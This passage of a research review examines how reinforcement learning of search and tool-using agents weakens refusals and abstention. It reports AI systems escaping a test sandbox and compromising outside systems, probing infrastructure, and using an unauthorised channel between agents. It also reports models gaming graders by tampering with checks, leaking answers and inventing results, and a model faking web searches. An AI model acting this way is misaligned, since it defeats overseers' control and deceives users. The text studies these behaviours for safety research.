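They also found that harmful text can redirect a response even after a long refusal has begun, so protecting more of the opening would not prevent this. They argue that models need to learn to recover from harmful text wherever it appears. For a search agent, that would include text that follows a harmful query.

Models seem to recognise harmful content well past the opening of a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and inserted it partway through responses. It reports that the model's internal state at this marker separated harmful from harmless content more clearly as the response went on. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned. It trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before it responds, which spreads the effect of safety training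 over the assessment instead of a few opening words.

A model with tools can also refuse a request in words and make the call anyway. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages. A written refusal appeared in the same turn as 33.6% of the calls the models made in response to harmful requests. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models tools and matching versions of harmful requests that the models had refused in chat. Between 10% and 52% of these versions led to an unsafe call, depending on the model.

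*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, none of which had been through the search training studied here. Just showing them a set of tools, while asking them to reply in ordinary text, reduced refusals by 6 to 39 percentage points. Part of that drop may come from measurement, since a judge model scored the plain conversations while software counted tool calls in the other condition. The harmfulness of a request was still easy to read from the models' internal activity, but with tools present, that signal had to be stronger before they refused.

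Training on written refusals can still reduce harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained their models on 80 harmful requests with plain refusals and 80 harmless examples, none of which involved tools. In three models, harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 points and harmless calls remained common. In the other four, the training also damaged ordinary tool use. Written refusal and tool use therefore rely on some of the same mechanisms, but how much they share depends on the model.

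### Equal credit for every query

Yang and colleagues report that GRPO lowered query safety more than PPO did. They say this is "likely because" GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same credit, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.

The GRPO and PPO runs differed in more than the algorithm. GRPO runs allowed up to four searches per question and PPO runs allowed two, so the GRPO models had more opportunity to learn search habits. GRPO's learning rate was half of PPO's, which by itself would probably have made its changes to the models smaller. Each configuration used only one random seed.

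The conjecture also doesn't explain why errors in assigning credit would accumulate in the harmful direction. PPO's predicted reward and GRPO's group average depend little on which token the model writes next, so the choice between them affects the noise in the updates much more than their average direction. Accidental credit for harmful queries should therefore even out over many batches, unless such queries tend to accompany correct answers.

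A fair test would give both algorithms the same search limit, tune their learning rates to produce similar overall change, and repeat the runs with several seeds. Adding step-by-step credit to GRPO, as ARPO does by branching after tool results, would test the idea more directly.

### Finding and steering a direction

Researchers can also look for the change inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a vector of several thousand numbers, its activation. To find a direction associated with harmful queries, they average the activations from two sets of cases and subtract:

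$$d = \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{harmful cases}) - \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{harmless cases})$$

Here $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer when the model begins a query. For any other activation $h$, the projection $h \cdot d / \lVert d \rVert$ measures how far it lies along the direction $d$.

Yang and colleagues computed the direction for Qwen by comparing its activations on harmful requests with and without an elicited search. Llama wrote too few queries in the ordinary condition for that comparison, so they computed its direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

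Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. While the model writes, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its activations, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha d$. Yang's group steered the instruction-tuned models before any search training, testing them on 271 harmful requests not used to compute the directions. Every response began with a search.

| Model and direction | α | Query safety | Safe queries out of 267 |
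|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no steering | 0 | 36.1 | 78 |
| Qwen, query direction | +2 | 64.5 | 158 |
| Qwen, query direction | −1 | 29.8 | 67 |
| Qwen, refusal direction | +2 | 66.5 | 178 |
| Llama, no steering | 0 | 27.6 | 57 |
| Llama, query direction | +2 | 54.5 | 132 |
| Llama, query direction | −2 | 18.8 | 38 |

About 22% of Qwen's queries were now about the "legal consequences of" the harmful act, and 17% were about its "ethical implications". Adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects, so general disruption of the model is unlikely to explain the change. The gains in the table may be somewhat inflated because they come from the best layers and strengths that Yang's group tried.

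### A problem with the sign

The signs in these results are inconsistent. Yang and colleagues defined the harmful cases as the positive class, so adding the direction should push a model towards harmful queries, but in both models it did the opposite. They still treated a positive projection as harmful when they later used the direction as a penalty in training.

One of the calculations may have a reversed sign. Alternatively, the direction may represent the model's recognition of harm instead of a tendency to behave harmfully. Adding it would then make a request seem more dangerous to the model, which would respond more cautiously. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added a harmful-minus-harmless direction to models answering harmless requests. Qwen3-14B's refusal rate rose from 0% to 33% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 1% to 24%, though two other models barely changed. This interpretation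 fits Llama's query direction better than Qwen's, because Llama's contrasts prompts.

The sign affects how to interpret the main finding about training. Yang's group report that search-trained checkpoints project about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as the starting models. If that end instead reflects recognition of harm, the trained models might be representing the harm more strongly and searching anyway.

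Yang's group also measured projections at later layers than those where steering worked best (28 versus 14 in Qwen, and 24 versus 20 in Llama). In Qwen, steering at layer 18 with the same strength as at layer 14 raised query safety only to 41.8. The effect at layer 14 therefore doesn't show that a shift at layer 28 changes what the model searches for. The ratio of 2.5 is also hard to interpret, because a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 gives the same ratio as one from 0.2 to 0.5.

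### Refusing and choosing what to search for

In Qwen, the query direction is nearly at right angles to a direction for refusal, so moving along one hardly changes the projection on the other. The way Yang and colleagues built the query direction may explain this. Both sets of cases involved harmful requests, so anything the model represents about the request being harmful should largely cancel in the subtraction, leaving mostly the difference between searching first and searching later.

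Orthogonality alone is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost orthogonal. Orthogonality also depends on which directions are compared. Yang's group computed a direction for Qwen from prompts, as they did for Llama, and it had a cosine of 0.55 with the refusal direction at one layer.

The steered queries provide better evidence. Steering with the refusal direction scored slightly higher on safety than steering with the query direction, but it did so by making Qwen write refusals as search queries. These apologies were harmless but useless as searches. Steering with the query direction still produced real searches, but on a different subject. Strengthening refusal may therefore stop some searches without teaching a model to write safer ones.

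Gupta and colleagues found a compatible result for other tools. A weaker refusal signal predicted unsafe calls in all five of their models. When they restored the signal to its level in ordinary chat, 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls disappeared, mostly because the model made no call. Of the calls that remained, at least 80% were still unsafe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites other work that separates recognising harm from carrying out a refusal.

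The decision to use a tool is related to refusal, though. In all seven models Nawal and colleagues tested, the refusal direction pointed partly opposite to the direction associated with making a tool call. Compared with steering along a random direction, steering along the refusal direction reduced harmful calls by up to 71 points in one model but increased them by 12 in another.

### What a control run would need to show

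Steering gives causal evidence that a direction in an instruction-tuned model's activations can change its queries. Projections onto that direction are larger after search training, but this correlation doesn't yet show that they cause the less safe queries. Training also changes many other features of the model's activations, and any of them could be responsible.

Researchers could test whether the shift causes the harm by resetting the projection in a trained model to its value before training. If it does, the model should regain most of the 8 to 14 points of query safety it lost in training. Adding the same shift to the starting model should also lower its query safety by a similar amount. Both tests need a comparison with shifts of equal size in random directions.

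Nawal and colleagues show why such controls matter. Removing a direction raised the rate of tool calls by 13 to 51 points in five of seven models when they tested it on the same requests they had used to choose it. When they tested it on different requests and compared it with a random direction, they found an increase in only four models, of 2 to 10 points.

A separate control is needed to show that the reward caused the change. Researchers could train a copy of the model on the same questions with the same tools, but shuffle the rewards among the attempts at each question. If its queries became just as harmful, the cause would be drift from repeated updates, not the reward for correct answers. A second copy, trained with the real reward but without a search tool, would show whether learning to search matters. If only the model rewarded for successful searches became more harmful across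 several seeds, the copying explanation would be much stronger.

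## Rewards that give nothing for stopping or refusing

Yang, Padarha and colleagues found that search training barely changed how firmly models refused plainly harmful requests. Training weakens a model's tendency to say "I don't know" much more easily. Both responses are forms of abstention, which means declining to answer or continue. A model may have reason to abstain if a request is harmful, it lacks the information, or the task can't be done. Typical rewards for tool use give nothing for abstaining in any of these cases.

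### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, guessing has an expected reward of $p$ and abstaining has 0, so guessing is better rewarded whenever $p$ is above zero. Likewise, if no outcome of a task scores below zero, continuing can't have a lower expected reward than stopping, which scores zero. This also holds with negative scores if stopping gets the lowest score, as it does in *ReTool*.

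If abstaining earns $a$ and guessing still earns $p$ on average, the model does better to abstain when $p$ is below $a$. With $p = 0.1$ and $a = 0.3$, abstaining is the better choice, but if abstaining earned nothing, the model would do better to guess.

A designer can also penalise wrong answers. If a wrong answer scores $w$, guessing earns $p + (1-p)w$ on average, and abstaining pays when

$$p < \frac{a - w}{1 - w}$$

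In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) set $a$ to 0 and $w$ to $-\lambda$, which gives a threshold of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of about 0.43 for wrong answers therefore gives the same threshold as a reward of 0.3 for abstaining.

These thresholds assume a model that knows its own chances and maximises expected reward. GRPO trains a model by comparing its attempts at the same question, which may or may not produce that behaviour. An abstention that scores 0 is below average if any other attempt succeeds and average if none does, so these comparisons can make abstention less likely but never more likely.

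Adding a small penalty for wrong answers can make models trained with GRPO abstain too often. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda$, and four of five attempts are wrong and one abstains. The mean reward is $-0.8\lambda$ and the standard deviation is $0.4\lambda$, so abstention has an advantage of $0.8\lambda / 0.4\lambda = 2$, whether $\lambda$ is 0.01 or 10. Yang, Zeng and Li prove this for groups of any size. When they used standard GRPO with a penalty of 0.1, which should make abstention worthwhile only below a 9% chance of success, models abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. They avoided this by not dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO.

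### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO, without tools, to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but all the problems in the standard training had answers, so that reply never earned a reward. The "hallucination tax" is the resulting tendency to answer unanswerable questions confidently.

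OpenAI's o3-mini made unanswerable problems by rewriting solvable ones, for example by deleting a necessary fact. In one original problem, somebody erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, the rest average 35 7/17, and the solver has to find the erased number. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has many solutions. A model that had been through standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

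Shi and colleagues tested the models on 246 problems of this kind, on 600 unanswerable word problems written by people, and on 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. The instruction-tuned Qwen with 7 billion parameters abstained on only 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, none of the four models abstained on more than 16% of any test set.

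They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which gave a reward of 1 for abstaining and 0 for any other answer. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after training without and with these problems:

| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, instruction-tuned | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 |
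| Qwen 7B, not instruction-tuned | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 |
| Qwen 1.5B, specialised in mathematics | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 |

The smallest model needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems before it learned to abstain reliably. Larger shares of unanswerable problems also reduced accuracy on solvable ones more. When half the problems were unanswerable, the untuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%. When 10% were unanswerable, most losses were 5 points or less, though three of the models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

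Because training on mathematics carried over to factual questions, Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. The 99% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical. A model that had learned to answer "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. Some of the training labels were also wrong. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems and judged about 87% to be unanswerable, so training sometimes rewarded models for abstaining on a problem that had a solution.

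### Abstention in search agents

The same loss occurs when models learn to search. Yang, Zeng and Li trained the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen with the *Search-R1* recipe and a prompt that allowed it to abstain. They tested it on questions whose answers they had hidden from the search engine. Abstention fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps across three random seeds.

However, some of the lost abstention was unhelpful, because the starting model often abstained even when the evidence was available. The models in this comparison abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing. Abstention also depends on the prompt. The published *Search-R1* model almost never abstained with its original prompt (0.2%), but when the prompt offered abstention as an option, it abstained on 36.6% of questions with missing evidence and 30.2% of questions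 with the evidence available.

### How much to pay for "I don't know"

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried several fixed rewards for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the threshold is $(a+1)/2$. They trained IBM's Granite, with 2 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 4 billion. The last two columns give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

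| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The thresholds explain much of this pattern. Each question had four possible answers, so a blind guess has a 25% chance of success. At a reward of −0.5, abstaining is never better than guessing, and neither model abstained. At 0.3, the outcome depends on the model's accuracy. Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly when forced to answer, for an average score of −0.06, while always abstaining earns 0.3. Qwen answered 67.5% correctly, for an average of 0.35, which is more than it would earn by always abstaining. A reward that makes one model suitably careful can therefore make a weaker model abstain too often to be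 useful. The test had only about 100 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Granite hardly ever abstained on open-ended mathematics before training. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never abstained, though it still got a third of the problems wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the model tried abstaining.

### A reward that depends on the question

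Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, adjust the reward to the difficulty of each question. Their method, Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL), trains search agents with GRPO. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and abstaining starts from a base reward of

$$r_{\text{base}}(q) = 1 - \max(p_q,\, 0.05)^{\gamma}$$

Here $p_q$ is the share of attempts at question $q$ that an ordinary search agent got right before this training. The "courage" factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values reduce the reward for abstaining. For a question with a 10% success rate, abstaining earns a reward of 0.9 when $\gamma$ is 1 and 0.37 when $\gamma$ is 0.2. When $\gamma$ is 0.2, a model whose chance of success equals $p_q$ would do better on average by answering if that chance is above about 25%.

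AWA-RL also adjusts the reward for abstaining during training, lowering it towards −1 if the agent abstains more often than the estimates predict and raising it towards 1 if the agent abstains too little. Another model scores how well the agent's citations support its answer, so the agent also receives credit for finding evidence.

The main experiments used the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen, first trained to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. The percentages below are averages over three sets of questions that require several facts. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct answers and abstentions.

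| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9 | 19.3 | 33.8 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 |

With $\gamma$ at 0.2, AWA-RL prevented about 16 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost about two correct ones. Precision, the share of attempted answers that are correct, rose from 0.559 to 0.662. The fixed reward of 0.2 prevented about as many wrong answers but lost six correct ones.

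When training started without the imitation stage, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining produced a model that abstained on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to abstaining being easier than a search that takes several steps. Their version of GRPO probably contributed too, because it divides by the standard deviation, so in a group with no correct answers a reward of 0.05 has the same effect as a reward of 1. AWA-RL avoided the collapse, answering 45.9% of questions correctly and abstaining on 24.6% with $\gamma$ at 0.2.

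Mixing in unanswerable questions worked less well here than in the mathematics experiments by Shi and colleagues. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, a model trained without the imitation stage abstained on 52.2% of test questions, while a model trained with it abstained on 1.8%. The second model had learned from successful searches and may have abstained too rarely for training to reinforce abstaining.

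An outside test casts some doubt on how robust AWA-RL is. Yang, Zeng and Li ran the published model on questions with missing evidence, and it never explicitly abstained. In about 60% of cases it was still requesting another search when it reached their limit of four, though its training had allowed 20 turns. The short limit explains some of the failure, but the model also abstained on at most about 1% of ordinary questions in their tests, compared with 19.2% in the original experiments. The reason for that gap is unclear.

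### Rewarding an explanation

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for identifying what is missing, because even a well-calibrated "I don't know" gives the user little to act on. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns 0.3, and a correct explanation of why there is no answer earns another 0.7. A small judge model compares the explanation with a reference. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns −1. All responses can also earn a point for format.

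They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, first by imitation and then with GRPO, using the unanswerable mathematics problems that Shi and colleagues had published. The table gives percentages on a test covering several subjects:

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
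| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Trained without the −1 penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Full method | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

Liang and colleagues' method raised accuracy on answerable questions from 48.8% to 57.2%, and they conclude that it preserves performance on those questions. The version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, so learning to abstain reduced the gain by about 10 points.

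*Abstain-R1* and AWA-RL reward different kinds of caution. In AWA-RL, abstaining can be the best choice on any question the model is likely to get wrong, including answerable ones. *Abstain-R1* penalises abstaining on answerable questions. If the model can't solve one, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1. The model learns to recognise faulty questions rather than its own limits.

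### Stopping partway through

An agent can also decide to stop in the middle of a task. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) train a small network to estimate at every token, from the model's internal activity, the probability that the current attempt will end in a correct answer. The model stops when this estimate falls below the reward for abstaining. On Olympiad problems, a Qwen mathematics model was right 43% of the time when it always answered. When it abandoned 90% of its attempts, it was right on 91% of those it finished.

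These models had no tools. For a search agent, another search has extra value because the agent can look at the result before deciding whether to stop. Suppose abstaining is worth 0.3, and one more search has a 20% chance of revealing the answer and otherwise reveals nothing useful. If the agent has to answer after searching, the search is worth at most about 0.2, so under the rule it should stop. But if it can still abstain when the search finds nothing, the expected reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.44, which is more than the 0.3 for abstaining now. Stopping can therefore be a mistake even when the agent's current chance of answering correctly is low.

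### Persistence in OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the test environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident examines how training may have encouraged such behaviour.

Tools and internet access sometimes failed during training, which made some tasks impossible to complete as intended. One agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a test website, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent took control of parts of the system outside its task, used them to change the time, and received a positive reward. A truthful report that the interface couldn't set the time would presumably have earned nothing.

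OpenAI later reviewed its agents' written reasoning and found that probing of infrastructure outside the task had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident. This is consistent with the reward reinforcing the probing, but without a comparison run that withheld the reward, the increase could also reflect a more capable model finding more opportunities.

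The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up on any task, and some used an unauthorised channel to exchange information with agents working on other tasks. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the channel, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

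Agents also used the channel more when they were allowed more reasoning, and OpenAI allowed some of them far more than its products do. Hard tasks take longer, so these figures can't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of spending longer on it. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's software and system prompt cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also plans to change its training rewards to discourage unsafe behaviour.

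### The value of persistence

A model that gives up easily is little use for difficult work. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of fixing a bug on each independent attempt, and tests show when it has succeeded. It will fix 10% of such bugs if it stops after one attempt, and 88% if it can make 20. OpenAI considers persistence crucial for complex tasks and points out that an unexpected shortcut is often what a developer wants.

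Search agents can also fail by stopping too soon. Yang, Zeng and Li added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a search corpus and left the original source in place. Agents then gave the false answer to 58–73% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The copies filled the top search results, and *Search-R1* stopped after an average of 1.9 searches instead of 2.5. Three agents examined more closely repeated the false claim on 25–34% of questions when they reached the original source and on 70–85% when they did not.

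More searching helped only if it found something new. When the researchers forced *Search-R1* to keep searching, it still repeated the false claim on 55.5% of questions. Their own method, which first trains a model on examples of tracing a claim to its source, reduced this to 28.9%. Penalising all long attempts would discourage this kind of checking as well as the behaviour that worried OpenAI.

### Harm, ignorance and impossible tasks

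The threshold applies to any reward, so refusing harm and admitting ignorance can be treated as the same problem. Davidov and colleagues used their stopping rule to avoid toxic text as well as wrong answers by changing what counted as success. When the model abandoned 30% of its responses, none of the rest were toxic.

But the two problems differ more as models improve. A more capable model should say "I don't know" less often because it is more likely to be right, but being able to write good instructions for money laundering is no reason to provide them. If the model has a 90% chance of completing such a request and abstaining earns 0.3, the expected reward is 0.6 higher for attempting it than for refusing. Refusing would earn more only with a harm term of more than 0.6.

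The experiments also suggest that refusing harmful requests and abstaining for lack of evidence are partly separate habits. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen that Yang, Padarha and colleagues trained to search still refused plain harmful requests about as firmly as before. When Yang, Zeng and Li trained the same starting model with a similar reward, its abstention for lack of evidence fell by at least 33 points. The prompts and scoring differed, so the comparison is rough. None of these abstention studies tested whether teaching a model to say "I don't know" also makes it refuse harmful requests.

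*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes infeasible tasks, which lack something they need, from ambiguous ones, which have unclear or conflicting requirements. It also includes "traps", which seem workable until the agent discovers an obstacle. In all these cases, the agent should abstain and identify the problem.

It can be hard to establish that a task is impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) creates infeasible tasks by running several agents on a solvable task, finding the tools that every successful run used, and removing those tools. An agent might still find a route that none of the earlier agents tried. That could be a clever solution or, as in OpenAI's training, a way around the limits of the task.

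A reward for abstaining doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop rather than break the rules. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and the agent has no chance of success by permitted means but a 50% chance by forbidden ones. A reward of 0.3 for stopping is still less than the 0.5 it can expect from breaking the rules. The reward has to distinguish between permitted and forbidden routes. Rewarding a correct account of what blocks the task, as *Abstain-R1* does for unanswerable questions, would at least give the agent a legitimate way to score when the tools fail.

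## Gaming of tool-use rewards and graders, and whether it spreads

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then behaved as if it had run a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking. It had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5-series models. Even if the arithmetic is right, the user may wrongly believe that the answer came from a web page.

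OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the same behaviour as deceptive, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Neither OpenAI's post on simulated deployment nor the accompanying paper explains what caused it. One plausible cause is a reward for using the web tool regardless of what the model used it for, similar to the search bonus in *R1-Searcher*. That would make the behaviour a reward hack in the narrow sense, because the model would have earned credit for research it hadn't done.

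OpenAI also tried to predict how often the behaviour would occur in later models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an existing model, removed the last response, and had the new model write a replacement. A grader model then counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in the replacements. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, but the rate in real use was 35.2.

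The forecast was also wrong about the direction of change. Williams and colleagues predicted that the rate would fall by about 85% from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but it more than tripled. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product, and suspect the software that generated the responses. The method worked much better for false claims about tools, such as inventing a tool's output. The rate of these claims rose from 65.0 per 100,000 turns to 206.8, close to the forecast of 198.2.

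### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used tasks that models could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. Some other tests of reward hacking use impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. Each agent had 15 minutes and could use a command line and Python. The tasks came in four families: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing missing records. Each family had six steps, which agents attempted separately or in chains.

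Software outside the agent's environment recomputed the correct results. A separate set of rules searched the record of the agent's actions for exploits, so a run could be correct and still count as exploitative. Thaman used six categories:

- **Leakage:** the agent takes the answer from files near the task that aren't part of it.
- **Tampering:** it changes the code or settings that measure its work.
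- **Sequence manipulation:** it skips required steps and makes up their results.
- **Proxy gaming:** it satisfies a superficial check, such as one for correct formatting, without doing the work behind it.
- **Special-casing:** it writes a solution that works only for the visible tests.
- **Denial of evaluation:** it tries to avoid a bad score by crashing or stalling the grader.

Sequence manipulation accounted for 31% of exploits and leakage for 24%. In one case of sequence manipulation, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a classifier and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, found that the program never opened the classifier, and submitted invented figures with an empty file.

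Leakage can be harder to classify. OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log, came across an index containing the answers, and copied them. The instructions hadn't mentioned the index or forbidden its use, and a human engineer might have used it too. Thaman manually checked 50 flagged runs and found three false positives, all borderline leakage cases in which the agent had listed a directory but not used its contents.

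In models whose reasoning is visible, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient or that time was short. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could miss the other 28%.

The table gives results for all 13 models. The harder task versions had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but allowed the same exploits.

| Model | Tasks completed correctly (%) | Exploit rate, standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, harder tasks (%) |
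|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 84.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
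| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Ability alone doesn't determine how often a model uses exploits. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but their exploit rates on standard tasks were 0% and 11.8%, respectively.

### What the DeepSeek comparison can show

Because DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, Thaman treats the gap between their exploit rates, 0.6% and 13.9% respectively, as strong evidence linking reinforcement learning to reward hacking. The sample sizes imply about 275 scored steps and chains per model, or roughly two exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

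The breakdown by task family is less convincing. Thaman reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 in each of the four families. With about 70 observations per family, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.4%, so those figures can't be simple proportions.

The comparison also doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly by imitation after pretraining, whereas R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. So R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning, but it also lacked the instruction tuning that might have discouraged cheating. Instruction tuning can matter a great deal, as it did for refusals after search training. A cleaner test would give V3 further reinforcement learning on tasks with exploitable graders and compare it with a copy trained on the same tasks with the exploits blocked.

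Thaman finds the same pattern at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where models that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher exploit rates. These comparisons are even weaker. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a higher exploit rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it is also older, and Anthropic may have improved its training or graders between the two releases.

### Hardening the environment

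Thaman then made the exploits harder to use by randomising intermediate results, verifying each step, protecting the files and programs used for grading, and restricting which files the agent could read. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%. The rate of correct completions hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. The exploit rate on the standard tasks in the table averages 4.6%, so the 6.5% presumably covers a different mix of tasks.

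Protecting the grading system was the most effective single measure, with a relative reduction of 41.5%. Restricting file access was second, with 36.9%. Thaman designed the original environment to resemble common practice. SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, also places test files where an agent can read them.

Hardening a test removes opportunities to cheat, but it doesn't change the model's tendency to cheat elsewhere. Hardening the training environments could do more, because training wouldn't reinforce the blocked exploits. Developers still have to anticipate the exploits, and a more capable model may find ones they missed.

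Exploit rates rose for all 13 models on the harder tasks, where a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The increases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were too small to rule out chance. Thaman suggests that models turn to exploits when honest work becomes much more complicated than the shortcut. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to come across an exploit, which may explain part of the increase.

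Exploits also became more common in longer chains, rising sharply at five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data hidden from the agent, and Thaman argues that agents cheat more when they can't verify their own work. But each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at five steps amounts to about five chains with exploits across all 13 models.

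### Newer models

These models mostly date from 2024 and 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, gives rates on impossible tasks with and without an instruction not to hack:

| Model and task | Without the instruction (%) | With the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5 | 20.0 |
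| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 24.0 | 31.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, computer use | 13.3 | 3.8 |

Mythos Preview hacked less than Opus 4.6 in every condition, but it still cheated on a fifth of the coding problems after being told not to. These rates can't be compared with Thaman's, because an impossible task has no honest solution.

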